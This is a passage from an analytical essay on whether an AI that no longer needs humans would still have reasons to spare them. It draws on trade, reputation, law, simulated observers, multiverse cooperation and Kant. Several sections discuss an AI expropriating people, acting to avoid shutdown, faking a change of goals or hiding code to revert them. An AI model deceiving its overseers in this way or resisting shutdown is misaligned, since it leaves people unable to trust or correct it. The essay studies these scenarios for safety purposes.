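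Restrepo explains why AI need not leave any essential work to people if its side of the economy is much larger than theirs, even though Ricardo's principle implies that each side should specialise. Suppose the AI in the battery example grows from ten machine-hours to ten million, and its need for pumps grows in proportion. The town can't make 20 million pumps, so the AI makes almost all of them itself. It won't trade more than 5 batteries for one of the town's pumps, because it can make a pump itself by making 5 fewer batteries. The town may well get more batteries per pump than before, but the AI would lose very little if the town stopped making pumps.

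As the economy adds computing power, people's combined share of income falls, even if their work is worth as much compute as before. If everyone's work together is worth 100 units of compute and the economy has another 900, people earn a tenth of all income. If the economy has another 99,900, they earn a thousandth. In the long run their share approaches zero. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, but that nobody would miss us in the world he models.

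On this model, the economists are right that independence is never complete, but it can come arbitrarily close. If a single AI ran the second economy, it would have a θ of 0.999, and by Mohseni's reasoning it would give up at most a thousandth of the resources to keep people working. A thousandth of an enormous economy might support everyone comfortably, but not if the price of land and energy had risen along with the economy.

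Restrepo argues that total wages would be higher than before AI. A group of workers could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so in a competitive market they must earn at least that much outside it. He grants that this fails if other resources, such as land, are scarce, because the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for those resources. People could still gain overall, he says, since they own the land as well as their labour.

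In *Discussion*, a reply to the paper, the economists Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) are less confident. They point out that scarce materials, space and energy could limit growth even if AI did all the work. They also worry that the owners of AI might gain enough political power to pay workers less than the market would. But they think full automation could be a long way off, because for many tasks AI still costs far more than a person. They cite a 2024 estimate that, for tasks computer vision can already perform, people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

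Before full automation, people with scarce skills might have a lot of leverage. Restrepo expects the wage for a skill to drop at once if an advance in AI suddenly automates the last task employers needed that skill for. The town's technicians might therefore be earning more than ever just before the AI stopped needing them.

### When would an AI pay?

Smith and Restrepo assume that an AI or its owner pays for what it uses. Henry Thompson (not the Thompson who replied to Restrepo) asks in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025) when a superintelligent AI that gave no weight to human welfare would choose to pay. In his example, the AI wants zinc to make paperclips, and people own the zinc. He analyses four games, each giving people fewer ways to resist than the last.

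In the first game, a government can punish theft. The AI would rather steal zinc than buy it, but would rather buy it than steal it and be punished. So it buys if it expects to be punished for stealing. People will punish it only if they would lose less by doing so than by tolerating the theft. Suppose they would lose 10 by letting the AI keep the zinc. If they would lose 4 by recovering it and punishing the AI, the threat is credible. If they would lose 15, the AI can steal safely.

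In the second game, no government can punish the AI, but people can move some of their zinc production to the territory of a rival AI that would take less from them. Thompson suggests the rival might be kinder or just want less zinc. If the first AI is patient enough, it takes only some of the zinc in each round so that people stay.

In the third game, people have nowhere to go. Thompson adapts an argument by the economist Mancur Olson about rulers with an *encompassing interest* in a country, meaning that they gain when it prospers. If the AI takes everything now, people will have less reason to make zinc later. It may therefore do better to tax them. Let S be what the AI gets by taking everything in the first round, s what it gets in each round after that, and T what it gets in every round if it taxes instead. (In the prisoner's dilemma, S and T stood for other payoffs.) The calculation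 is the same as for grim trigger, so taxing is at least as good when

**δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s)**.

If S is 10, T is 4 and s is 1, the threshold for δ is 6/9, or about 0.67. An AI with a δ of 0.9 would value taxing at 40 and stealing at 19. With a δ of 0.5, it would value taxing at 8 and stealing at 11, so it would take everything.

Thompson expects a digital AI to be patient, since it can keep backup copies of itself and has no natural lifespan. He also assumes that s is lower than T, partly because of comparative advantage. The AI could use its processing power for something like interstellar engineering and leave the zinc to people.

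His formula can be extended to a case he doesn't examine, in which the AI gets better at replacing what people produce. After seizing the mines, the AI could run them with its own machines, and better machines would raise s. The threshold would be 0.86 if s were 3 instead of 1, and 0.98 if s were 3.9. At 4, the AI would get as much in each later round without people as it could get by taxing them, so no amount of patience would make taxing worthwhile.

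In the last game, the AI has only one chance to take anything, so it has no future taxes to protect. People respond by making only as much zinc as they need, which leaves little to steal. If the AI wants more, it has to pay in advance and collect the zinc later. Thompson bases this on Peter Leeson's study of trade with bandits in west central Africa before colonial rule. Suppose buying zinc is worth 10 to the AI, and ignoring people and looking elsewhere is worth 7. The AI will pay in advance if it values zinc delivered later at least 70% as much as zinc delivered now. If looking elsewhere were also worth 10, the AI would ignore people rather than accept any delay.

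People can withhold their future output by working less, and as Thompson says, nobody can steal what doesn't exist yet. But the mine already exists, so if the AI wants the ore or the land above it, people can't withhold them that way.

Thompson concludes that people face the worst outcome only if the AI is impatient and they can't punish or escape it. This underestimates the danger from an AI that can replace them, because once s reaches T, the AI's patience no longer protects them. Even where his condition for taxing holds, it guarantees only that people survive and keep some income, and they get nothing in return for the tax. He similarly says that an AI that enslaved people would provide food, health care and education if these increased what it could extract over time. By that logic, it would have no reason to look after anyone too old or ill to work.

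He considers a self-sufficient AI only briefly. He thinks it would have little reason to steal from people but might harm them as a side effect of pursuing its goals. People could then pay it to stop. If its pollution cost people 10 and the AI could prevent it for 3, any payment between 3 and 10 would leave both sides better off. But people would have to pay with something the AI wanted and couldn't make or take for itself more cheaply.

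### Letting AIs own things

Trade also requires the AI to trust people, at least while they can still shut it down. If somebody promises to pay an AI for its work and then refuses, the AI can't sue. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. They think this would make people safer, because AIs would have something to lose by attacking them.

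In the basic model, people and an AI each decide whether to attack the other or leave it alone. Each gets 3,000 if neither attacks, and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and permanently disables the other, which gets nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the disabled side can't retaliate in a later round. But if contracts made a long series of small trades possible, both sides would have more to lose by fighting.

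Suppose each side would gain 250 a year from trade, and δ is 0.9. Those gains are then worth 2,500 in total, which raises the value of peace from 3,000 to 5,500. Neither side now gains by attacking if the other stays peaceful. But each would still attack if it expected the other to, because it would get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by staying peaceful. Rights would therefore make peace possible but wouldn't guarantee it.

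Salib and Goldstein restrict their argument to AIs that are highly capable but not vastly superhuman at everything, so it doesn't cover an AI that needs nothing from people. A contract with people would be worth nothing to such an AI, so in the example peace would still bring it 3,000 and a successful attack 5,000. It would need some other reason to respect people's property, perhaps that other AIs relied on the same laws.

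## Could other AIs, the law or unknown observers supply the incentive?

An AI that needs nothing from the town might still need something from others who care how it treats the town. Neighbouring towns gave the AI this kind of reason to cooperate earlier, when it still traded with them. People can't give that reason to an AI that doesn't need them, but other AIs might, or a legal system that AIs share, or beings the AI has never met.

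### A good name among AIs

Suppose ten AIs run most of the economy and trade with each other constantly. One of them is the town's neighbour. If it evicts the townspeople, the other nine may wonder how it would treat them in turn. The AI would lose little by putting its solar panels somewhere else, and it could avoid those suspicions.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, extend this idea to an AI that has no equals yet. Even if it quickly became the most powerful agent in the solar system, it might expect to meet others elsewhere in the universe one day, and its treatment of life on Earth would give them useful evidence of what it values. It could try to disguise its values, but that would mean acting against its own interests.

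An AI gains little trust by doing a good deed that requires little of it, but could lose a lot by failing to do it. Suppose the other AIs think the neighbour is as likely to be treacherous as trustworthy. Suppose also that a trustworthy AI would spare the town 99 times in 100, and that a treacherous one would do so 90 times in 100 because it gives up so little by sparing it. If the neighbour spares the town, the others should raise their estimate that it is trustworthy from 50% to only about 52%. If it evicts the townspeople, they should lower their estimate to about 9%.

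This is the best case for the town, and it assumes that trustworthy AIs hardly ever evict helpless neighbours. But an AI might keep every agreement with its equals and take whatever it likes from everyone else. If the other AIs think that's normal, they learn nothing from an eviction about how that AI will treat them. European governments behaved much like this in the nineteenth century. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, they agreed on rules for claiming territory on the coasts of Africa without inviting any African ruler. A government that seized land there remained an acceptable treaty partner in Europe.

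The other AIs would have a better reason to care about the town if they feared becoming weak themselves. Suppose one of them thinks it has a one-in-five chance of falling as far behind the neighbour as the town has. It would want to know how the neighbour treats those who can't resist, and its best evidence would be how the neighbour treats the town. AIs in a fast-changing world might all have this worry. However, they could deal with it by agreeing to protect any AI that falls behind, and nothing would oblige them to include people.

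### Law that AIs need for themselves

People might not need a special agreement with AIs if the AIs' ordinary laws already covered people. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson compares living among vastly more capable robots to retiring abroad. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they care less whether the locals value those skills. They look for people they like, low prices and safety from theft. Hanson thinks people should want much the same from robots, and should worry less about whether robots share their values. If robots kept the peace with people under the same law they used among themselves, people could live well on their savings even though they were marginal to the economy.

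In the town's case, the AIs would need property law even though they would not need the townspeople. The rule that stops one AI from seizing another's chip factory would also stop the neighbour from seizing the town's fields.

Hanson doesn't explain in that post why the AIs wouldn't make an exception for people. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a post on LessWrong, offers two reasons. The first is that law is a commitment by everyone in a very large group to side with whoever is being dominated. Anyone who wants to rob the town therefore has to recruit a majority, measured by power, before word gets out. Each AI that hears of the plan risks punishment for joining or even for keeping quiet, so it has reason to report the plotters. The second is that a successful robbery sets a precedent. The robbers would then belong to a smaller group whose members had all seen a majority plunder a minority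 and get away with it.

Suppose ten AIs own 100 each, and each would gain 1 if they took everything people own and shared it out. Doing so might set a precedent for a later robbery in which nine of the AIs turn on the tenth, chosen at random, and half of the victim's wealth is destroyed in the fighting. In that later robbery, each AI would have a one-in-ten chance of losing 100 and a nine-in-ten chance of gaining about 5.6, for an average loss of 5. Robbing people would therefore leave each AI worse off on average if it raised the chance of the later robbery by more than 20 percentage points.

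According to the post, both reasons might apply to AIs because neither depends on empathy. The post also acknowledges that human history is hard to interpret here. For example, nobody organises a majority to rob left-handed people, but most people wouldn't want to do that even if it were legal.

The argument depends on power being widely spread. An AI stronger than everyone else combined would need no allies to form a majority, and three AIs that together controlled half the world's power could conspire more easily than millions of AIs could. One reader replied to Hanson that a shared law would need effective ways to prevent anyone from centralising power.

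Even if power is widely spread, the AIs might agree to rob only people. Robbing people sets a precedent that would worry the AIs only if they didn't know who would be next. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* raises this problem itself. If there is an obvious line between the victims and everyone else, each robber can expect the others to join in and the robbery to end there. In the example, if robbing people raised the chance of a later robbery by only 5 percentage points, each AI would gain 1 and lose 0.25 on average, so it would have reason to join.

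California's land laws show that general property rules can protect people with very little power, but also that a legislature can exclude a group from them. In 1913 the state barred immigrants who were ineligible for citizenship, which in practice meant those from Asia, from buying land unless a treaty gave them the right. Other Californians' titles remained secure, and the law lasted until the state's supreme court struck it down in 1952. Jukichi Harada, a Japanese immigrant in Riverside, bought a house in 1915 in the names of his three American-born children. The state sued, and in 1918 a judge allowed the children to keep the house because they were citizens. They were too young to threaten anyone or offer much in return, but they had the same legal status as most of their neighbours. The legislature could exclude immigrants like their father without endangering anybody else's property,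 and humans might be just as easy to exclude.

The LessWrong post suggests blurring the line by having a wide range of robots and human–robot combinations, and warns against giving the two groups separate laws from the start. The proposal by Salib and Goldstein (2026) to give AIs the private-law rights that corporations already have would fit this advice. But a shared law is easier to set up while people still have influence over its content. A reader of *Chalmers Reply #2*, another of Hanson's posts, points out that ownership is a social and political convention. People would own their savings only as long as those with power kept treating them as owners.

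Secure property also might not be enough to live on. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson accepts that richer neighbours could outbid people for things in limited supply, such as sea views. He thinks modest savings would still keep many of a person's descendants alive, because interest rates have long been high and typical wages are far above subsistence. This depends on how fast the price of necessities rises. A fund of 100 that earns 5% a year can cover living costs of 3 a year for ever if those costs rise by 2% a year. If AIs' demand for land and energy made the costs rise by 8% a year, the fund would be empty in about 25 years.

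### Goals that others can read

Reputation and law discourage bad conduct by penalizing it. Miller and colleagues think an AI might also rewrite its own final goals to become a more attractive partner, and that a more intelligent AI would be better at seeing when this was worthwhile.

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a problem that such a change could solve, known as *Parfit's hitchhiker*. A man is stranded in the desert, and the only driver who passes will take him to town if he pays her when they get there. He has no money with him, so he can only promise. Both of them care only about themselves, and the driver is very good at telling whether people mean what they say. The man knows he will have no reason to pay once he is safe in town, so he can't sincerely promise to, and the driver leaves him in the desert. He would be better off if he were someone who kept promises even when he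 gained nothing by it, provided the driver could tell.

Miller and colleagues describe a similar game between an AI and a woman, Alice. The AI promises Alice a reward for treating it nicely, but once she has done so, it has no reason to give her the reward. If the AI could visibly change its goals so that it hated breaking its word, Alice would trust it, and it would do better even by its original goals.

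They also tell a story in which this protects everybody. An AI that wants only paperclips learns that its programmers are thinking of turning it off. A promise to look after them would not be credible, since the AI would break it as soon as it could do so safely. So it rewrites its goals to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want. Later it worries that other people will fear it and turn it off, so it gives a third of the weight to the flourishing of humanity. It made these changes because it needed people's permission to keep running, but it still has the new goals when it becomes able to overpower everyone, and so it no longer wants to.

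Miller and colleagues argue that an AI would normally change its goals in this way only if it expected the change to serve its old goals better, it cared how others would treat it, and others could at least partly observe its goals. An AI that quickly became the most powerful being in the universe would have nothing to gain from anyone's trust, so they expect it to leave its goals alone. Similarly, the man in Parfit's story benefits from being readable only because he needs a ride. If he could walk to town, he would have no reason to become someone who pays the driver.

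People would therefore have to strike their bargain while they still controlled something the AI wanted, and they would have to be good at judging whether it would keep its word. Suppose an AI gets 100 if it is released and keeps everything, but people will release it only if they believe it will hand over a fraction *f* afterwards. They always recognise an honest AI, and they catch a dishonest one with probability *d*. An honest AI gets 100(1 − *f*), and a dishonest one gets 100(1 − *d*) on average, so the AI does better by being honest only if *d* is greater than *f*. People would have to catch more than half of all dishonest AIs to get half of everything, but only slightly more than one in a hundred to get a hundredth.

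Even a modest bargain requires people to respond to what the AI will actually do. If they can't tell honest AIs from dishonest ones, and release half of each because the odds seem acceptable, an honest AI that hands over half gets 25 on average and a dishonest one gets 50. An AI that can mislead people therefore has an incentive to do so. Miller and colleagues say that an AI would be better off pretending to change its goals than changing them. It might also change them sincerely but hide a program that would later change them back. If people could read an AI's goals well enough to rule all this out, they might be able to build an AI that treated them well without any bargain.

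Other AIs would probably be better than humans at reading an AI's intentions, and they would have more to offer it. Miller and colleagues think an AI that could prove its honesty but chose not to would look dishonest, so AIs might come under pressure to reveal their goals to each other. This helps humans only if the goals revealed include some concern for humans. An AI could bind itself to keep its word to other AIs but not to anyone else, much as Gauthier's constrained maximiser limits the pursuit of her own interests only with those who can benefit her.

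Concern for people might spread among AIs if one of them already had it. Miller and colleagues suggest that allies could take on part of each other's goals, so that each would have less reason to betray the others. In their story, the former paperclip maximiser passes on a little of its concern for humanity to its allies. But AIs might also bargain this concern away. Suppose one AI wants paperclips and another wants thumbtacks, and to seal an alliance, both adopt an equal mix of the two goals. They then meet a stronger AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goals. By their new goals, a world with a great many thumbtacks and no paperclips is better than a war, so they agree. The first AI has consented to each change, but it now hates paperclips. An AI that began by caring about people could become hostile to them in the same way. Miller and colleagues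 suggest that an AI could guard against this by refusing any later change that was worse by its original goals.

Fierce competition among AIs would leave even less room for people. If AIs were struggling to survive, and those whose goals most pleased their partners got the most resources, each would have to give up almost everything else it cared about. AIs might agree to limit this competition, but each would be tempted to cheat.

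### Observers nobody has met

An AI that knows of no equals might still have reason to cooperate with humans if it suspects it is being watched. In *Message to Any Future AI*, Turchin (2021) tries to persuade an AI that killing people is not in its interest. He describes a 2007 proposal by Rolf Nelson, in which people would promise that if they ever built a friendly AI, it would simulate the hostile AIs that might have existed instead and turn off any that destroyed humanity. A hostile AI that read this promise couldn't be sure it wasn't one of those simulations, so it would have some reason to leave people alone.

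Turchin recognizes that a hostile AI might doubt that anyone would ever build the friendly one, or that the friendly one could model it accurately. Another problem is that Nelson's promise is a threat. Miller and colleagues argue that an AI could protect itself against blackmail by changing its goals so that it hated giving in, and letting everyone know. An AI that had done this would ignore Nelson's threat.

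In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) considers a broader class of observers. He defines the *cosmic host* as the being or beings whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. It might consist of simulators, galactic civilisations, superintelligences or gods. Bostrom thinks such a host probably exists, partly because it could exist in so many ways. For example, we might be living in a simulation, or the universe might be so large that advanced civilisations are bound to have arisen somewhere.

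The host might be able to influence an AI that it can't reach. Suppose a distant civilisation works out what an AI in our position would do. If it predicts that the AI will spare its creators, it calculates some extra digits of pi in its own galaxy. An AI that values digits of pi wherever they are calculated, and expects such a civilisation to exist, has a reason to spare people even though the AI and the civilisation never exchange a signal. Bostrom also suggests that an AI might later come within the host's physical reach.

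He expects superintelligences to follow the host's norms if doing so is prudent. If the reasons are moral, superintelligences may follow the norms only if they are already morally motivated. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a 2026 response, objects that the idea relies on poorly supported assumptions about what advanced AIs and aliens would want and whether they would come to think alike.

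### What sparing the town is worth

Turchin estimates that an AI could treat humanity well with a millionth of its resources. For an AI that controlled a galaxy, that would be the energy of about 100,000 stars. Suppose the AI has a million units of resources and must give up 1 to spare the town. If observers exist who approve of its choice, they will reward it with 10,000 units, and it values every unit equally.

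If there is a chance *p* that observers would reward it for sparing the town and a chance *q* that they would reward it for taking the land, sparing the town is worth it only if

**10,000(*p* − *q*) > 1**.

| Chance of reward for sparing, *p* | Chance of reward for taking, *q* | Expected advantage of sparing, before cost | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0 | 10 | spare |
| 1 in 20,000 | 0 | 0.5 | take |
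| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0 | take |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95 in 100,000 | 0.5 | take |

In the first row, the AI should spare the town even though it is 99.9% sure that no one will reward it. In the last row, it is just as likely to be rewarded for sparing the town, but it is nearly as likely to be rewarded for taking the land, so it should take the land. The AI therefore has to know something about what the observers want, because without that knowledge even a tiny sacrifice can be too large to justify.

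Bostrom gives one possible reason why the host would reward the AI for taking the land. If failed attempts to align AIs usually produce the same goal, and the host consists mostly of AIs produced this way, it might prefer ours to share that goal, even if pursuing it takes a lot of resources. He thinks the host may care more about whether a new AI is cooperative, and whether limited resources can satisfy its goals, than about exactly what those goals are. An AI could be cooperative in this sense without caring about people, as long as the other members of the host didn't care about them either.

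Turchin argues that the two sides don't cancel out, because killing people can't be undone, while an AI that spares them can change its mind later. This is a good reason for an AI to wait while it is still learning about its situation, as long as waiting is safe and uses few resources. But it isn't evidence of what the observers want, and it weakens as the AI becomes more confident that it has nothing left to learn.

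Observers who did care about people might also accept less than the townspeople hope for. If they only wanted humanity preserved, the AI could store detailed scans of the townspeople, using a thousandth of the resources, and take the fields. The AI might also refuse to act on very small chances of very large rewards. Miller and colleagues point out that an agent that always acts on such chances is easy to exploit, since anybody can claim to control an enormous punishment. They add that an AI might change its goals to protect itself.

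### Distant agents who reason alike

The last possible incentive would apply even if no one watched the AI or predicted what it would do. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) builds on what the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called *superrationality*. In Oesterheld's version of Hofstadter's example, twenty people receive the same letter, and each must reply C or D without talking to the others. Replying C earns the other nineteen people $2 each, while replying D earns the sender $5. Everyone gets $38 if all choose C and $5 if all choose D. But whatever the others do, each person gets $5 more by choosing D.

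The letter adds that the twenty were chosen because they think alike about such puzzles, so my choosing C is some evidence that the others will too. If choosing C should raise my estimate of the chance that each of the others chooses C by *k*, I can expect $38 × *k* more from them and give up $5. Choosing C is worth it if *k* is above about 13 percentage points, even though my choice has no effect on theirs.

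Oesterheld applies this to a universe so large that many agents elsewhere reason as we do. Suppose an AI can give up 1 unit of value, by its own values, to achieve something that distant agents would value at 100. Doing so is evidence that similar agents elsewhere will do the same for its values. In *Invitation to comment on a draft on multiverse-wide cooperation*, Oesterheld explains that an agent may help someone who can never help it back, because this makes it more likely that others in a similar position will help the agent. This reasoning doesn't require anyone to check what the agent did.

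This could help the town in two ways. Distant agents might care about beings like the townspeople, and the AI would then serve those agents' values by sparing the town. The townspeople might also count as participants themselves. Oesterheld says that we should benefit superrational agents even if they can't benefit us, so being powerless would not exclude the townspeople.

This gives the AI a reason to cooperate only if it counts its own choice as evidence about other agents' choices. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) lists evidential decision theory, functional decision theory and some versions of causal decision theory as theories under which it would. An AI that considers only what its choice will cause would take the land. The AI must also care about what happens in places it can never reach. For example, an AI that values only the digits of pi calculated on its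 own machines has nothing to gain from an AI calculating pi in another galaxy.

The distant agents must also resemble the AI enough for its choice to be evidence of theirs. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) warns that the argument for superrationality fails when agents are not identical, or don't know that they are. Agents that differ may disagree about who should get most of the gains, which turns an apparently simple decision into a negotiation.

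Accepting all of this would not make an AI kind, because it cooperates with agents who reason like it only to get more of what it wants. If the townspeople would deliver their goods whatever the AI was going to do, it does better by taking the goods and giving nothing back. Being able to cooperate with its own copies gives it no reason to treat the townspeople differently. Distant agents who like people could give it a reason to spare them, but only if those agents want this enough to make up for the digits of pi it would give up. They might get more by dealing with AIs that already care about people, which could do what they want while giving up less of their own goals.

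An AI that spares people to protect its reputation or keep the law in force depends on other AIs rather than people. One that spares them to please simulators or a cosmic host depends on those observers, or at least on its belief in them. If it outgrew the other AIs or stopped believing in the observers, it would lose its reason to spare the town. Correlated reasoning works without anyone to watch or punish the AI, but the AI must still want something that distant agents can provide. Only an AI that has really changed its goals could stop depending on others altogether. It would have needed someone when it made the change, but afterwards it would protect the town because it wanted to.

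## What does Kant add by separating moral from instrumental reasoning?

Trade, reputation and law can each give an AI a reason to treat people well, but only if doing so serves something it already wants. Hume thought that reasoning about what to do always starts from wants. Kant thought that an agent could also use reason to work out what to do without starting from its wants.

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant contrasts instrumental reasoning, which works out how to get what one wants, with *pure practical reason*, which determines what to do without relying on any desire the agent happens to have. Both are uses of practical reason, which Kant identifies with the will. Writers often get this wrong by contrasting instrumental reason with practical reason as a whole. The dispute is over whether pure practical reason exists, since hardly anyone doubts that people reason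 about means.

### Skill, prudence and morality

For Kant, an imperative is a statement of what someone ought to do but might not do. He calls it a *hypothetical imperative* if it holds only for those who want a certain end, and a *categorical imperative* if it holds whatever the agent wants.

Kant divides hypothetical imperatives into two kinds. *Rules of skill* give the means to an end, whether or not the end is good. As rules of skill, a doctor's instructions for curing a patient are no better than a poisoner's for killing one. *Counsels of prudence* concern a person's own happiness, which Kant thinks everybody wants. These counsels are less reliable because nobody knows exactly what would make them happy. Wealth may bring worry and envy, and a long life may be mostly miserable. Counsels of prudence can therefore recommend frugality or a sensible diet, but strictly speaking they can't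 command anything.

A person can escape a hypothetical imperative by giving up the end. If the poisoner no longer wants to kill, he no longer has a reason to measure the dose. Moral commands don't lapse in this way. Kant thinks they all rest on one categorical imperative, which is to act only on a maxim that you can at the same time will to be a universal law. A *maxim* is the principle a person actually acts on, such as "when I am short of money, I will borrow some and not pay it back".

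Korsgaard (2024), in *How We Can Be Free*, reconstructs Kant's step from a command without conditions to one about universal laws, using the rule that we should make only promises we intend to keep. If this rule held because God commands it, it would bind only those who had to obey God, and if it held because honesty benefits us, it would bind only those who benefit from honesty. A rule for every rational being therefore can't get its authority from a further rule or purpose that only some of them have. Without any such condition, a maxim can conform only to the form of a law, so it must be a principle that could hold for everyone.

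In this argument, Kant describes what a categorical imperative would have to be like if there were one. He admits that he hasn't yet shown that one exists and leaves that task to the last part of the book.

### The honest shopkeeper

Kant describes a merchant who charges everyone the same price, even a child. Where trade is brisk, a prudent merchant does this for his own advantage. He need not care about his customers or about honesty.

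A reputation-based account explains the shopkeeper's honesty well. Suppose he would gain 1 by overcharging the child and would lose 50 in later trade if people found out. He does better by being honest if the chance of discovery is above 2%. The account also explains why Kant mentions brisk trade, since overcharging is harder to hide where many customers can compare prices.

But the account doesn't distinguish this prudent merchant from the dutiful one Velleman describes, who would like to shortchange his customers and refrains only because it is forbidden. While honesty is profitable, both charge the same prices. If the chance of discovery fell to 1%, the prudent merchant would have a reason to overcharge the child, but the dutiful one would still have a reason not to.

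Kant says that only the dutiful merchant's honesty has moral worth. He even denies moral worth to people who help others because they enjoy it, which many readers find harsh. His more important point here is that an agent may lack sympathy, just as it may lack a need for customers. He imagines a man who is cold by temperament and indifferent to other people's suffering, perhaps because he bears his own so well. In Kant's view, this man has as much reason to help as anyone else.

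We can't tell from conduct alone which reason someone is acting on. Kant points out that "you ought not to make a deceiving promise" may really be advice about not losing one's credit, and that a secret fear of disgrace could lie behind any honest act. The townspeople faced the same problem when they tried to infer from the AI's regular deliveries whether it cared about them.

### The lying promise

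In Kant's best-known example, a man needs money and can get it only by making a promise to repay it that he knows he can't keep. Kant first asks whether lying would be prudent. It might be, though losing people's trust could hurt the man more than his present difficulty. A general policy of honesty is safer, but lying can sometimes be very advantageous.

Whether lying would be right is a different question, which Kant answers in four steps.

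1. The man states his maxim: when he believes he is short of money, he will borrow some and promise to repay it, though he knows he never will.
2. He imagines this maxim as a law of nature, so that everyone in his position does the same.
3. He asks whether he could carry out his plan in that world. He couldn't, because lenders would know what such promises were worth and would laugh at them.
4. He concludes that he can't will both the lie and a universal law of lying. His plan works only because other people keep a rule from which he is exempting himself.

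Hume's sensible knave would point out that one more lie would make almost no difference to the practice of promising. Kant can accept this, because he isn't predicting that the lie will destroy the practice. The knave still fails Kant's test because he depends on others not behaving as he does. Whether the lender could later help or harm the borrower is also irrelevant, so a bank with a team of lawyers and a widow with no family have the same claim to the truth.

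A borrower might try to pass the test by making his maxim very specific. If it applied only to red-haired men borrowing on the 3rd of March, lenders would still trust almost everyone, even with the maxim as a universal law. Kantians usually answer that this isn't his maxim, because he is lying to get money he needs and would lie just as readily on the 4th.

This test has more trouble with force than with lying. A liar needs people to believe him, but an agent can seize land without being believed. A Kantian could reply that whoever takes land wants to keep it, and nobody could count on keeping land if everyone took what they liked. That reply works against a human thief, but it is less convincing against an agent so strong that nobody could take the land back.

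The test has a similar weakness when applied to helping people. Kant imagines a prosperous man who wishes others no harm but won't do anything for them. Kant accepts that the human race could survive if everybody lived like this, and might even do better than it does now, when people talk a great deal about kindness and then cheat each other. But he says the man can't will universal indifference, because a time may come when he needs other people's love and sympathy.

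Kant's argument relies on the possibility that the man will need help, though Kant isn't warning him that others will refuse to help him if he refuses to help them. Barbara Herman defends the argument in *Mutual Aid and Respect for Persons* (1984) by arguing that no human being can guarantee that they will never need others' help with an end they can't abandon. That is surely true of human beings, but it gives a being that would never need help no reason to reject universal indifference.

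### Picking the strategy you would want everyone to play

The economist John Roemer has turned a similar idea into a method for choosing strategies. In his *Kantian optimisation*, each player chooses the action that would be best if everyone chose it (Istrate, 2021, *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*).

In the original exchange between the AI and the town, each side gets 3 if both deliver and 1 if both withhold. A Kantian optimiser compares only these two outcomes, so it delivers. An ordinary player takes the other side's move as given, and so withholds.

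Sometimes the best common strategy is to choose at random. Istrate discusses a puzzle of Hofstadter's in which twenty people may each send in their name, and a sender wins a prize only if nobody else sends one. Nobody wins if everyone sends a name or if no one does. Everyone does best by sending a name with a probability of one in twenty. Each person then has about a 1.9% chance of winning, and somebody wins about 38% of the time.

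This uses the same mathematics as the superrationality that Oesterheld built on, but Roemer's players ask only what would be best for everyone to do, without treating their own choice as evidence of anyone else's. Jon Elster, whom Istrate cites, calls this reasoning magical thinking, since one player's choice to deliver doesn't make the other deliver. Istrate replies that people do reason this way, and that he is describing the habit rather than recommending it.

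The method works much less well when the players' positions differ. Suppose the AI no longer needs the town. It gets 5 on its own, loses 2 by sending electricity, and gains nothing from the technicians' work. The town gets 1 on its own, gains 5 from the electricity, and loses 1 by sending the technicians. The AI's payoff again comes first.

| | Town delivers | Town withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **AI delivers** | 3, 5 | 3, 6 |
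| **AI withholds** | 5, 0 | 5, 1 |

If both sides did the same thing, the AI would prefer that both withhold, since it would get 5 instead of 3. The town would prefer that both deliver, since it would get 5 instead of 1. So if both practise Kantian optimisation, the AI withholds and the town delivers. The town ends up with 0, its worst possible result, though both sides have followed the method correctly.

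We could describe the strategies differently, so that "doing the same" meant helping anyone in need when able. But the AI would still compare its own payoffs, and a general practice of helping would leave it worse off. Istrate extends Roemer's idea, but only for certain symmetric games, and suspects that no general version would be useful in practice.

According to Istrate, Roemer recognises that his idea is only loosely connected to Kant's. Roemer's players judge a universal practice by their payoffs, which represent what they want. Kant rejects a similar use of the Golden Rule, which tells us to treat others as we would like them to treat us. He notes that many people would happily go without help from others if this excused them from giving any.

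### People as ends

Kant's own argument for helping people was open to much the same complaint, since it appealed to the help a person might need one day. He does better with another version of the categorical imperative, the *formula of humanity*, which requires us to treat humanity, in ourselves and in everyone else, "always at the same time as end and never merely as means". The translator, Allen Wood, explains in a note that "humanity" here means the capacity to choose ends, find means to them and organise them into a whole. Wood also points out that when Kant later worked out a full system of ethical duties, he based only the duty to help others on the idea of a universal law and derived the other fifteen from the formula of humanity.

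A customer uses a baker as a means of getting bread, but not merely as a means, because the baker knows this and has agreed to it. The man who makes a lying promise uses the lender merely as a means, because the lender can't agree to a plan that works only if he doesn't know about it. Kant thinks the wrong is even plainer in attacks on people's freedom or property, so the formula covers the seizure of land, which the earlier test had trouble with. Under the formula, taking the townspeople's fields without their agreement is wrong even if they could never have stopped it.

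The formula also requires more than leaving people alone. Kant says humanity could survive if people neither harmed nor helped one another, but that this would be only a negative kind of respect. If other people are ends in themselves, their aims must be mine too, as far as possible. So if I can easily hold back a flood from a village, I have a reason to do it even if nobody there can repay me.

Kant argues for the formula by separating worth that depends on what someone wants from worth that doesn't. A pump has worth only while somebody wants water pumped. If everything had worth only in this way, no principle could bind everyone. But Kant says that each of us thinks of our own existence as an end in itself, and that every other rational being does so on the same rational ground. He admits that he is assuming, at this stage, that the ground is the same.

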